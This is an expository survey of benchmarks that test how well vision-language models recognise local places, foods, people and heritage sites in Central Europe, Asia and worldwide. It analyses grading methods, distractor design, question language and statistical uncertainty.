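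Differences in difficulty between picture and text questions on the same topic are harder to rule out. A writer who has a photograph of a bus stop or a stadium writes a question about it, even if nobody would have thought to ask about it in a text question. To measure how much the picture itself lowers accuracy, researchers would have to ask for the same fact twice, once with the subject's name in the question and once with only the photograph. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* describes tests of this kind.

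### What the human graders found

Native speakers graded the development answers of nine open-weight models, five on text and five on pictures, with Llama 4 Scout in both groups. They spent 106 hours on this and judged each answer on four yes-or-no points:

- whether it was correct, given the reference answer;
- whether everything in it was true;
- whether it kept to what the question asked;
- whether it was grammatical and in the right language.

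Two people graded every answer independently, and it passed on a point only if both agreed. A refusal could not count as true.

Llama 4 Scout got 14.6% of the Czech picture questions right in Czech, and 11.1% when only answers that passed on all four points were counted. The stricter rule lowered the score of Llama 3.2 Vision, which was also in the German study, much more, from 9.7% to 1.8%. Nearly all of that drop came from the last point, because the model often found the right answer but gave it in faulty Czech or in another language. Many of the models in the German study failed in a similar way when they recognised a bird but could not give its German name.

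The graders generally agreed well on correctness, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.84, which is read the same way as Krippendorff's alpha. For Czech pictures, kappa was 0.65 in Czech and 0.58 in English. That set has so few correct answers that a handful of disputed ones lowers kappa a lot, but the low agreement still makes the Czech picture scores the least reliable.

### How far the model judge agreed with them

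For automatic grading, Libovický and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. It received the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, but not the picture, and had to reply yes or no.

The judge and the human graders agreed on 91% to 95% of Llama 4 Scout's picture answers in the local languages. Most of these answers were plainly wrong and easy to reject, which makes high agreement easier to reach. Among the answers that the humans accepted, the judge rejected about one in five for Czechia and Slovakia and nearly one in four for Ukraine. On text questions, it rejected about one in twelve of Scout's correct answers. A picture question such as "What is in the picture?" can have several good answers, and a judge that cannot see the photograph can only compare an answer with the reference.

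Nobody in the study graded GPT-5's answers by hand. If the judge was as strict with GPT-5 as with Scout, GPT-5's true score on the Czech pictures would be somewhat above 50%, and its gap with the text questions would shrink by a few points but not close.

Simpler scoring methods did worse, and one of them failed on Ukrainian. ROUGE, a common measure, counts the words that an answer shares with the reference. On text questions, its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the human verdicts in Czech and only 0.15 in Ukrainian. The Ukrainian figure is low because the standard version of ROUGE discards Cyrillic letters, as Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) point out in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*. A benchmark builder who relied on ROUGE would conclude that models know almost nothing about Ukraine. The measure chrF, which compares short runs of letters instead of words, avoids this problem but gives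 credit for accidental overlap. The model Maya got 0.9% of the Czech pictures right and still scored 11.6 out of 100 on chrF.

Eigler and colleagues used the human grades from *CUS-QA* to test a cheaper way of checking measures of answer quality. They had a language model rewrite the reference answers at six levels of damage, from harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication. A good measure should give lower scores as the damage grows. They ranked the measures by how well their scores tracked the damage and compared this ranking with one based on the human grades. In their best set-up, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.96 for Czech and Slovak and 0.82 for Ukrainian. The method would help people build benchmarks in languages for which nobody has paid graders, though the lower Ukrainian figure suggests that it works less well in some languages.

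### The language of the question

Every question about a picture exists in both the local language and English. The table gives the share of answers that the human graders marked correct, and the share that the model judge marked correct, for the two best open models on the development half.

| Pictures | Model | Humans, local language (%) | Humans, English (%) | Judge, local language (%) | Judge, English (%) |
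|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | Llama 4 Scout | 15 | 13 | 15 | 16 |
| Czech | Gemma 3 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Slovak | Llama 4 Scout | 24 | 19 | 19 | 16 |
| Slovak | Gemma 3 | 19 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Ukrainian | Llama 4 Scout | 30 | 26 | 25 | 30 |
| Ukrainian | Gemma 3 | 25 | 19 | 22 | 21 |

The human graders rated the local language higher in all six rows. The judge rated English higher in three of them, including Scout's answers about Ukraine, where the judge scored English 5 points ahead and the humans scored it 4 points behind. Based on the judge's scores, the 2025 version of the study recommended asking models about Slovakia and Ukraine in English, but the human grades do not support that advice for these two models. For Llama 3.2 Vision, the humans found almost no difference between the languages, while the judge again favoured English.

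The same thing happened with text questions. By human grading, Llama 3.3 70B answered 58.7% of the Czech text questions correctly in Czech and 52.5% in English, while the judge's scores for the two languages differed by about one point. The judge accepted many English answers that the graders rejected. Part of the difference may come from the human grading, since the graders had to agree for an answer to pass and agreed somewhat less often on English answers.

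Most of these differences are only a few points, and the Slovak development set has 118 pictures, so the effect of English is small whichever grader is right. Asking in another of the local languages has a much larger effect. Libovický and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate each question and reference answer into the other two local languages. When they asked Scout about the Czech pictures in Ukrainian, the judge's score fell from 15.0% to 4.9%, or from 34 pictures to 11. On the Ukrainian pictures, switching from Ukrainian to Slovak cut the score from 25.0% to 14.2%. The photographs were the same each time, so Scout must have recognised some subjects that it could not name, or could not name acceptably, in the other language. Spelling may account for some of this. A Ukrainian answer has to give a Czech surname in Cyrillic, and if the model and the translator spell it differently,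 the judge may not recognise the two spellings as the same name.

### Words inside the picture

Libovický and colleagues sorted the pictures by whether they contained visible text and compared the human grades, whereas De Leon and colleagues cropped signs and captions out of the pictures of Philippine heritage sites. When asked in the local language, Llama 4 Scout gave fully satisfactory answers for 20% of the Czech pictures with text and 9% of those without. The figures were 41% and 13% for Slovakia, and 39% and 27% for Ukraine.

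Judging by the percentages, the development half had only about 40 Czech, 29 Slovak and 46 Ukrainian pictures with text. Even so, the Slovak ones accounted for 12 of Scout's 24 good answers on Slovakia. A sign over a door can name a building that the model would otherwise not know, much as the packet names the product in the German supermarket pictures. Scout's scores on pictures without text are a better guide to what it recognises by sight, and they are roughly one in ten on Czech and Slovak subjects. Its scores on portraits from these two countries were even lower.

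Text in the picture doesn't always reveal the answer. For example, a sign may show a street name when the question asks for the architect. Pictures with text may also differ from those without it in other ways, since signs are more common on well-known town buildings than on mountains. The comparison therefore gives an upper limit on how much reading the text helps.

### Looking the answer up

The revised study also tested whether models do better with retrieval-augmented generation. For each text question, a search program chose a passage from the local Wikipedia, and the model received it with the question and could use or ignore it. This technique suits *CUS-QA* because the writers took every fact from Wikipedia, although models also train on Wikipedia and may have already learned the answers.

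The experiment left out the picture questions, and its results do not carry over to them. The question "In which city is the Tatra factory located?" includes a useful search term, "Tatra". Searching for "What is the name of the singer in the picture?" would return pages about singers in general, because the question names no one. A system would have to identify Karel Kryl, or match his face against labelled photographs, before Wikipedia could help. If a question asked who built a castle, a lookup could supply the answer once the model had named the castle, but for most of the items described here the name is the answer.

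## Multiple-choice tests on Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines and China

Unlike *CUS-QA*, where a model has to write the answer itself, four benchmarks on Asian countries are multiple-choice, so their scores also depend on the wrong options (distractors). The Philippine benchmark *Tanawpamana* shows how large this effect can be by pairing the same photographs with two sets of distractors.

### The same photographs with easy and hard options

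De Leon and colleagues collected one photograph of each of 499 sites listed in Talapamana, the official Philippine registry of heritage property. Most of the photographs came from Wikimedia Commons, and any added text was cropped out. The benchmark has 4,046 questions with four options each, and 1,960 of them test recognition. Half of the recognition questions require the model to choose the name that matches a photograph, and the other half require it to choose the photograph that matches a name.

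The registry doesn't sort sites by type, so one researcher assigned them to ten categories, including religious buildings, old houses, bridges and military structures. The team drew wrong answers at random, from other categories for the easy questions and from the site's own category for the hard ones. They left 18 "miscellaneous" sites out of the hard questions because these sites don't look alike.

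The evaluation covered seven models. Three were the smaller, cheaper versions of current commercial models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), two were current open-weight models (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick), and two were older models (GPT-4o Mini and Qwen3-VL-8B). All seven scored between 90.0% and 99.2% on the easy questions. On the hard ones, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 92.9% and the other six scored between 58.5% and 69.4%. Gemini's score fell by 6.3 points from the easy to the hard questions, while the others' scores fell by between 25.6 and 31.5 points.

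The easy questions mostly test category-level recognition. The hard ones come closer to testing entity-level recognition, but guessing still inflates the scores. If a model recognises a share *k* of the sites and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 69.4% then means that it recognises about 59% of the sites, and 58.5% means about 45%. The true shares are probably lower, because a model that can rule out one or two options guesses correctly more than a quarter of the time.

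De Leon and colleagues suggest that Gemini does better because it tells similar buildings apart more precisely, not because it has broader knowledge of landmarks. But matching a church to its name also requires a learned link between the two, so Gemini has probably learned more of these links than the other models. Captioned copies of the same Wikimedia photographs may have been in its training data. Because the benchmark has only one photograph per site, it cannot show whether a model would also recognize the building in other photographs.

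### Asking for a location by name and by picture

Unlike *CUS-QA*, *Tanawpamana* has 499 pairs of questions that ask for the same fact with and without a picture. One question in each pair names a site and the other shows its photograph, and both ask which of four areas it is in: Metro Manila, the rest of Luzon, the Visayas or Mindanao. Luzon has 173 of the sites, so a model that always answered "Luzon" would score 34.7%.

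Every model did worse with the photograph. Gemini fell 7.6 points, from 91.2% to 83.6%, and Qwen3-VL-8B fell 7.8. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell the most, by 24.0 points each. De Leon and colleagues conclude that the models often know where a site is but cannot reliably use that knowledge when they see only a picture. In the sample of Gemini's wrong answers that they read, Gemini had typically mistaken the site for a different one and given that site's location.

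These losses are only a rough measure of failed recognition. The name of a town hall or church may include the name of its town, so a model can sometimes locate a site from its name without knowing anything else about it. A photograph lacks this clue, though a building's style may hint at the region. A small loss may also mean that the model could locate few sites even when given their names.

### Official status and region

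Sites with high official status were harder for the models than other sites, contrary to what De Leon and colleagues expected. This group consists of UNESCO World Heritage Sites, candidates for that list, and sites that the Philippine state has declared National Cultural Treasures or Important Cultural Properties. On the hard questions, the seven models averaged 61.9% for these sites and 74.1% for the rest.

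Churches account for about half of the gap. Religious buildings make up 44.2% of the high-status group but only 3.5% of the others, and the models averaged 55.2% on them. When the researchers recalculated the scores as if both groups had the same mix of categories, the gap shrank to 5.7 points. Based on the site-to-site variation in accuracy that the paper reports, the margin of error for a difference between groups of this size is roughly 5 points, so the remaining gap could be largely chance.

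If the difference is real, the way the team collected the sites may explain it. They included every high-status site they could find a photograph of, but added other sites only to fill gaps in the collection, and those other sites may be better known. A building can have an official title without being famous, and the benchmark has no human baseline to show which sites Filipinos would recognise.

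Models did even worse when asked which of four named sites holds a particular title, scoring between 34.3% and 59.1%. Only Gemini got more than half right. Some of the test's answers may be out of date, because the team used the registry as of January 2026 and officials updated it in May.

The researchers also looked for a regional gap. On the hard questions, the models averaged 69.1% both for sites in Mindanao and for those in the rest of the country, even though photographs of Mindanao were scarce.

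This comparison could have missed a gap, because only 52 of the 481 sites in the hard questions are in Mindanao. To estimate the uncertainty, De Leon and colleagues drew random samples from their sites 10,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. In 95% of the samples, the difference fell between 7.7 points against Mindanao and 7.5 points in its favour. They also calculated that a comparison of this size would usually detect only gaps of about 11 points or more.

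Mindanao may be at a small disadvantage despite its equal score, because its mix of sites was easier. Only 10% of its sites have high official status, compared with 45% elsewhere, and high-status sites were harder. That difference alone should have put Mindanao 2 to 4 points ahead. The score also doesn't cover Mindanao's less documented sites, because the benchmark includes only sites with a public photograph.

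### Distractors that take local knowledge

De Leon and colleagues drew distractors at random within a category. A benchmark builder can also write each one so that only someone who knows the country can tell them apart. Park, Baek and colleagues (2024) did this for Korea in *Evaluating Visual and Cultural Interpretation*. Their benchmark, *K-Viscuit*, has 237 pictures and 657 questions in English about everyday subjects such as food, clothes, games and architecture. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo drafted most of the questions from examples written by Koreans. Native speakers then checked the drafts and set aside many that were factually correct but missed the cultural point.

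The instructions called for distractors that come from Korean culture and resemble the correct answer in colour, shape or texture. In one example, the answer is *sarangchae*, the men's quarters of a traditional house. The distractors are *anchae* (the women's quarters), *sadang* (the family shrine) and *daecheongmaru* (the wooden-floored hall). Someone who knows only that the picture shows an old Korean house can't tell which answer is correct.

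All four are parts found in many houses, and none is a particular building. The instructions discouraged proper names, recommending "University building" over "Ewha Campus Complex". *K-Viscuit* therefore mostly tests whether a model recognizes Korean categories, while the hard questions in *Tanawpamana* test whether it knows particular places.

When distractors are close to the right answer, one of them may also be correct. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes distractors for different types of error and a review step checks whether any of them could also be correct. In *K-Viscuit*, the Korean annotators had to catch such cases.

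GPT-4o scored highest on *K-Viscuit*, with 89.5%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro with 81.6% and GPT-4 Turbo with 80.8%. GPT-4 Turbo had drafted the questions, but this gave it no obvious advantage. Claude 3 Opus scored 70.0%, and the best open-weight model, Llama 3.2 11B, scored 68.0%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

Besides the 237 recognition questions, *K-Viscuit* has 420 that ask for cultural knowledge about the same pictures. One question shows Cheomseongdae, an ancient observatory, and asks the model to link it to the Griffith Observatory in Los Angeles. Most models did better on the knowledge questions than on the recognition questions. When Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o Mini the recognition question and its answer before the matching knowledge question, its score on the knowledge questions rose from 74.3% to 81.3%, so some of its errors had evidently come from not recognising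 the subject of the picture.

### Snacks, signs and certificates in Taiwan

In *TaiwanVQA*, Hsieh, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern, with models scoring much higher on recognition than on reasoning. Nine annotators took their own photographs of foods, signs, festivals, landmarks and other parts of Taiwanese life, so models are unlikely to have seen the pictures in training. The benchmark has 1,000 of these photographs, each with one recognition and one reasoning question in Traditional Chinese, and the researchers kept the rest as training data. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all four orders of the options, the rule Liu and colleagues introduced with MMBench.

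One recognition question shows a Taiwanese snack, with oyster omelette, sweet potato balls, beef soup and oyster vermicelli as the choices. The answer is the vermicelli, and a model can pick it by noticing the thin noodles, without having learned the dish's name. Another pair of questions, from the training part, is about a 1931 diploma from Taipei Imperial University. The recognition question asks for the degree, which is printed on the diploma. The reasoning question asks for the university's current name, National Taiwan University.

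Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 93.4% on recognition and 85.3% on reasoning. GPT-4o scored 87.3% and 67.5%. Two large open-weight models from China came close to GPT-4o, with InternVL3-78B scoring 86.5% and 65.1% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scoring 84.6% and 62.1%. Llama 3.2 90B, an American model of similar size, scored 62.7% and 40.3%. Animals and plants were the hardest recognition topic even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.1% on them and 96.0% on food.

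Reading ability raises many of these scores. In 344 of the 1,000 recognition questions, the model has to read text in the photograph, such as a shop sign. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 89.5% of these correctly and 66.0% of the others. The difference was only about 6 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Reading also explains much of an earlier result in which Chinese models came first. *A Benchmark for Visual Question Answering for Taiwanese Daily Life*, an earlier report on the same benchmark by Hsieh, Liu and colleagues, found that Qwen2-VL-72B scored 83.7% on recognition and GPT-4o 73.6%. The much smaller Qwen2-VL-7B was almost 17 points ahead of GPT-4o on questions that involved reading, but about level with it on the others, at 72.6% and 72.5%. GPT-4o's score rose from 73.6% to 87.3% between the two reports, possibly because OpenAI updated the model under the same name or because the questions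 and instructions changed slightly.

To check that the questions depend on the photographs, Hsieh and colleagues also asked them without any. GPT-4o still answered 24.6% of the recognition questions correctly in all four orders, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 22.2%. These scores are what one would expect from models with stable preferences and no useful clues. Random guessing would almost never be right in all four orders, but a model that always prefers the same option, wherever it appears in the list, will be right about a quarter of the time by luck. On the reasoning questions, the five models in this check scored between 15.3% and 30.8%, so at most a few of those questions can be answered from the text alone.

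### Chinese heritage sites and the human baseline

*ChinaHeritaQA* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) mixes close and distant distractors in the same question. Each question has five options. When the question asks for a site's name, the options are the correct site, one of the same type, one in the same province, another Chinese site and one outside China. The benchmark covers 51 of China's UNESCO World Heritage Sites, with 2,279 photographs from the social network Weibo and 14,133 questions. The questions also ask about a site's history, its function and the dynasty in which it was built.

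In one question, the models had to find the photograph of the Longmen Grottoes, which are known for their Buddhist rock carvings. They all chose the Dazu Rock Carvings, the only other option of that kind. The remaining pictures showed the gardens of Suzhou, monuments in Dengfeng and the Blue Mountains in Australia. Across all such questions, 57.6% to 77.4% of each model's errors were sites of the same type as the correct answer, although these made up only a quarter of the distractors. Options unlike the correct answer do little to make a question harder. For example, one question about a building's age lists "the era of EU integration" beside four periods of Chinese history.

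Zhang and colleagues compared six open-weight models, all from Chinese developers, with three Chinese college students. The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, chose the right name for 95.1% of the photographs, compared with 76.0% for the students. Across all seven question types, the model averaged 81.5% and the students 67.3%. Both scored lowest on dating the buildings, with 64.4% for the model and 44.7% for the students.

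The students answered only 350 questions, 50 of each type, so a score of 76% on one type has a margin of error of about 12 points. They were also partners in the project or co-authors of the paper, and none was a heritage expert. Even so, the gap in naming sites is too large to be chance. UNESCO sites have encyclopedia articles and captioned photographs in many languages, which gives a model an advantage over a student who has visited only a few of them. The result shows that models do well on internationally documented sites, but it is little evidence of how they do on subjects that only Chinese people know.

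*K-Viscuit* gives better evidence of local knowledge because its human comparison included outsiders. On 50 of the questions, 20 Korean graduate students averaged 80.2% and 14 Americans averaged 47.0%, though most of the Americans said they were at least somewhat familiar with Korean culture. The gap is good evidence that the questions are about things Koreans in particular know. GPT-4 Turbo did about as well as the Koreans on the same questions.

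| Test | Pictures | Questions | Distractors | Best recognition score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanawpamana | 499 | 4,046 | From another category (easy) or the same one (hard) | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 99.2% easy, 92.9% hard | None |
| TaiwanVQA | 1,000 | 2,000 | Written by Taiwanese annotators | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 93.4% | None |
| K-Viscuit | 237 | 657 | Drafted by a model to look similar, checked by Koreans | GPT-4o: 92.4% | Koreans 80.2%, Americans 47.0%, on 50 mixed questions |
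| ChinaHeritaQA | 2,279 | 14,133 | One of the same type, three more distant | Qwen3-VL-8B: 95.1% | 76.0% for naming sites |

The best recognition scores are close, but they do not mean that models know the four places equally well, because the tests use different distractors and no model took all four. Gemini models led both benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 that included them. *ChinaHeritaQA* tested no commercial models, so Qwen's first place there does not show how it compares with Gemini on Chinese sites.

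### Does asking in the local language help?

The evidence is mixed. On *ChinaHeritaQA*, the models did better in Chinese than in English. The difference was largest, at 6.1 points, when they had to find the photograph that matched a name, and smaller for questions about a site's history, which depend less on the exact name. Zhang and colleagues note that they wrote the questions in Chinese and translated them into English, so flaws in the translation may explain some of the difference. All six models also came from Chinese developers, who probably trained them on a lot of Chinese text.

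Translating the English questions in *K-Viscuit* into Korean did not improve scores. Park and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo for the translation. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.6% in English and 80.8% in Korean, Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.0% to 65.3%, and GPT-4o fell from 89.5% to 76.6%. Poor translation may be the reason, since a wrong word for one of four closely related terms can spoil a question. GPT-4o scored 79.8% when given both versions, below its English-only score, which suggests that the Korean text misled it, so the results are better evidence about machine-translated questions than about Korean.

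In *CUS-QA*, which used native speakers as translators, human graders found a small advantage for the local language. *TaiwanVQA* has no English version, so it cannot be used to test for this advantage.

### What disappears when the options do

Hsieh and colleagues also asked the *TaiwanVQA* questions without options, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each model's written answer matched the reference. The table gives results for the recognition questions. The last two columns cover only those that do not involve reading text in the photograph.

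| Model | With options (%) | Open answer (%) | Drop (points) | No reading, with options (%) | No reading, open answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4 | 79.5 | 13.9 | 91.5 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 77.5 | 9.8 | 85.1 | 73.0 |
| InternVL3-78B | 86.5 | 65.9 | 20.6 | 82.8 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 84.6 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 79.3 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.2 | 76.4 | 7.8 | 80.5 | 70.9 |
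| Llama 3.2 90B | 62.7 | 49.8 | 12.9 | 63.6 | 50.6 |

When given answer options, InternVL3-78B scored less than a point below GPT-4o and slightly above Gemini 2.5 Flash, but without options it scored more than 10 points below both. InternVL could often pick a Taiwanese dish or plant from a list but could not name it without one.

These drops probably understate how much the options help, because a model had to answer each multiple-choice question correctly four times in a row but each open question only once. If each multiple-choice question were asked once, as is usual, the scores would be higher and the drops larger. Park and colleagues found that requiring correct answers with the options in every order lowered scores on *K-Viscuit* by 17% to 30% of their original value.

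Some of the drop may also come from grading. Nobody checked GPT-4.1's verdicts by hand in this experiment, and Hsieh and colleagues say that the results need further verification. For example, a model shown a photograph of a bowl of noodles could answer with a broader name than the reference, and GPT-4.1 might mark that answer wrong.

The instructions for the open questions also forbade phrases such as "uncertain" or "unidentifiable", so a model that didn't know had to guess. Park and colleagues did not require a guess in a smaller experiment on Korean food. They put 80 questions without answer options to LLaVA-1.6-13B, an open-weight model, and two Koreans graded the replies. The model got 29 right, or 36%, compared with 45% on the food questions when it had options. It gave false information in 34 cases, and in the other 17 it described the picture but did not answer the question. In a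 multiple-choice test, it would have had to guess on those 17, and about four of the guesses would have been correct by chance.

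## Tests that cover many countries at once

Separate benchmarks for single countries cannot show which country models know best, so several research groups have put many countries into one test, where the same models answer every question under the same rules. One run gives some information about dozens of countries, including ones such as Mongolia that rarely have their own benchmark. However, these tests cover each country in less depth, usually with only a few hundred questions, and no single team can judge whether the questions about 30 countries are equally hard.

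### CVQA: contributors in 30 countries

*CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,374 multiple-choice questions about 5,239 pictures from 30 countries. Its contributors, recruited through networks of language researchers, had to speak a local language fluently and know the culture. About 89% had lived in the country for more than 16 years. Anyone who supplied at least 100 checked questions became a co-author.

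Contributors chose the pictures, wrote each question with one correct answer and three distractors in the local language, and translated everything into English by hand. The guidelines recommended using their own photographs, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. This worked well for food but less well for celebrities and distant landmarks. For those, contributors could use openly licensed pictures from the web. Contributors also blurred any text that gave away the answer. Another contributor for the same country and language then checked each question.

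The questions in *CVQA* fall into ten categories, including landmarks, plants and animals, brands and products, food, and public figures and pop culture. Some ask for a name, such as that of a dish. Others need little local knowledge, such as a sample question asking what colour T-shirt the youngest person in a group is wearing. The overall score therefore mixes recognition of specific entities with ordinary picture understanding.

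Romero and colleagues divided the questions in *CVQA* into 39 country-language pairs, each with at least 200 questions and an average of 266, or about 27 per category. With 27 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 19 points, so *CVQA* gives only a rough measure of, for example, how well a model knows Mongolian celebrities. *TaiwanVQA* has 2,000 questions about Taiwan alone.

The best open model in the 2024 study, LLaVA-1.5-7B, scored 49.6% with English questions and 35.5% in the local languages. In English it did best on people and everyday life (58.9%) and worst on pop culture (44.5%) and food (45.4%). Romero and colleagues also tested it without showing the options, counting whichever of the four answers it gave the highest probability as its choice. Its score fell to 30%, only 5 points above guessing. It would probably do worse if it had to write its own answer, as in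 *CUS-QA*, because this method still limits it to four answers.

### Did GPT-5 improve on CVQA?

In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on *CVQA* and reported a score of 74.7%. They compared this with what they describe as the best result in the *CVQA* paper, 48.7% for InstructBLIP, an open model from 2023.

The main results of the *CVQA* paper also include two commercial models. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 66.9% in English and 68.5% in the local languages, and GPT-4o scored 75.4% and 74.3%. GPT-5 therefore did about as well as GPT-4o had a year earlier. With 10,374 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so the small difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is not meaningful.

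Irawan and colleagues left the country out of their prompts, whereas Romero and colleagues' main results come from prompts that name it. The omission probably put GPT-5 at a slight disadvantage at most, because naming the country changed the open models' scores by less than 3 points and did not always raise them.

It is unclear why the score has stayed at about three quarters. GPT-5 may recognize few local subjects that GPT-4o didn't, or many of the remaining questions may have ambiguous pictures or disputable answers. Testing local residents would help distinguish between these explanations, since they would also do badly on faulty questions, but the published results cover only models.

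Irawan and colleagues did find progress on *WorldCuisines*, a multiple-choice test about food from 189 countries. GPT-5 identified the dish 92.7% of the time and its country 78.4% of the time. The previous best results, both from GPT-4o, were 88.4% and 66.5%. Food is one of ten categories in *CVQA*, so an improvement there may not show up in the overall score.

### From everyday customs to registered heritage

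Two other tests from 2024 covered fewer countries or asked for different skills. *CulturalVQA*, by Nayak and colleagues, asked open-ended questions about roughly 2,300 pictures of food, drink, clothing, rituals and traditions in 11 countries. Models did best on North America and much worse on Africa. *GlobalRG*, by Bhatia and colleagues, asked models to find pictures of a universal idea, such as a wedding, from many countries, and to mark where a culture-specific object appears in a picture. Neither GlobalRG task requires the model to produce a name. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

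*GIMMICK*, by Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), extended the approach to 144 countries. It has six tasks about 728 cultural events and practices, both tangible, such as food, and intangible, such as rituals. Some tasks test whether a model knows where a practice comes from, and others test more detailed knowledge. The paper evaluated 31 models, 20 of which could process pictures.

Schneider and colleagues found that models did better on tangible subjects, such as food, than on intangible ones, such as rituals. This may be because a dish can fill a photograph, while a photograph of a ritual may show only people in costume, who could be at any of several festivals. Models were also better at identifying the broad region a practice comes from than at answering detailed questions about it.

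*GIMMICK* also found a strong bias towards Western cultures and a strong link between model size and score. In the German study, larger models did not always score higher. The two results are compatible because *GIMMICK* compares models over a much wider range of sizes, where a general trend can hold even if some pairs of models go against it.

### Naming the country of a picture

In *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked six models where pictures were taken. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and two versions of the open model Gemma 3. The pictures came from Country211, a collection OpenAI made from photographs with GPS coordinates. It has 100 pictures from each of 211 countries and territories.

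This design removes the differences between question writers, but it tests a different ability from the German study. Most of the photographs do not show a famous subject. They include landscapes, rooms, posters and people in the street, and Kadiyala and colleagues acknowledge that even a native of the country could not place some of them. A model can also get the country right from a flag or the script on a sign without being able to name anything in the picture.

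The models answered in three formats. In one, they had to name the country without being given options. In the other two, they chose among five countries, with the four wrong options either drawn at random or taken mainly from the country's neighbours. Kadiyala and colleagues added a few wrong options by hand for countries that are culturally close but far apart, such as Mexico for Spain. The table gives the average accuracy of the six models for half of the study's 16 regions.

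| Region | Open answer (%) | Similar distractors (%) | Random distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 49.1 | 69.0 | 85.5 |
| East Asia | 43.6 | 71.6 | 83.8 |
| North America | 41.9 | 73.7 | 80.2 |
| Western Europe | 30.9 | 57.9 | 77.5 |
| Southern Africa | 20.4 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Caribbean | 13.6 | 50.5 | 71.4 |
| Central Africa | 11.8 | 57.0 | 68.2 |
| Central America | 11.1 | 69.7 | 68.0 |
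| All 16 regions | 27.7 | 63.1 | 76.1 |

Lucky guesses explain only part of the difference between the formats. If the models had guessed at random whenever they did not recognize the country, a score of 76.1% with five options would mean that they recognized it in about 70% of the pictures, yet they named only 27.7% without options. Options help mainly because they let a model rule countries out. Given a picture of a tropical coast, a model can reject Norway and Mongolia, and may be left with the right answer even if it could not have named the country without options.

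The regions' ranking also depends on the question format. Southern Africa scores highest of the 16 regions on multiple-choice questions with similar distractors, but among the lowest on open-ended questions. A study that used only one format would therefore identify different regions as weak depending on which one it chose.

Kadiyala and colleagues conclude that the bias is not simply Western, since models did better on South Asia and East Asia than on Western Europe when giving open answers. This seems to conflict with *GIMMICK*, but the tasks differ. The Country211 result may also reflect how often the models guessed certain countries, since all six named the United States, India and Brazil far too often. Many of the wrong answers for pictures from Africa and rural South America were "India".

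When a model names one country by default, its score for that country includes pictures it did not recognise. Suppose a model recognises 20 of the 100 pictures from India and answers "India" for half of the rest. It will score 60% on India, although it recognised only 20% of the pictures. Researchers can detect this by also checking how often the model's "India" answers are correct. GPT-5 seems to do something similar. In the main experiment by Irawan and colleagues, which added misleading flags and landmarks to pictures, it often answered "India" or "China" when it was wrong and had not followed the misleading clue.

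Average accuracy changed by less than 2% across prompts in English, Hindi, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish. Spanish prompts helped with pictures from Spain but hardly with those from Latin America, and Portuguese prompts helped with pictures from Brazil but lowered the score for Portugal. The prompt language had little effect because the answer was a country, not the name of a local singer or bird.

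### WorldVQA: one score for China and the rest of the world

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can name particular things. It has 3,500 questions that require open answers, in nine categories: nature, places and architecture, culture and crafts, objects and products, vehicles, entertainment, brands, sports, and people. The team works at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models.

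The rules are meant to test recognition alone. A question must not require calculation, reading text in the picture or knowing a further fact about the subject. An answer must be as specific as the reference answer, so "dog" is wrong if the picture shows a Bichon Frise. Zhou and colleagues also compared the pictures with two large public web collections and discarded near copies. They replaced many of these with screenshots from videos, which models are less likely to have seen with a caption.

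Despite these rules, some questions ask for a kind of thing rather than a proper name. The published examples include the Cape of Good Hope, the EgyptAir logo and a Chinese temple, but also a roll cage, a shell bag and the floor exercise in gymnastics.

About 36% of the subjects are specific to China, and that share must stay below 50% in every category. Of the 3,500 questions, 1,260 (also 36%) are in Chinese. In the published examples, the Chinese questions are about Chinese subjects, such as the Shanghai Stadium, and the English ones are about everything else. If this is true of all the questions, the test cannot separate the effect of the prompt language from that of the picture's country, which the German study could do.

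#### What the scores include

When Zhou and colleagues published the test, no model reached 50%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.4%, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 46.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 36.8% and GPT-5.2 28.0%. The largest Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 23.5%, so not all Chinese models did well. These scores leave out questions about people, because several commercial models refused to answer most of them. The remaining eight categories contain about 3,000 questions. With that many questions, the margin of error is almost 2 points, so Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Kimi K2.5 could be due to chance.

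The test's makers chose questions by a method that keeps scores low. They gave all candidate questions to five leading models, removed those that all five answered correctly, and then removed some of the remaining easy ones at random. None of the five models could answer 28% of the questions in the final set. If that set had included another 1,000 questions that every model gets right, Gemini 3 Pro would have scored about 61% instead of 47.4%. A score of 50% therefore has no special meaning, although the differences between models are still informative.

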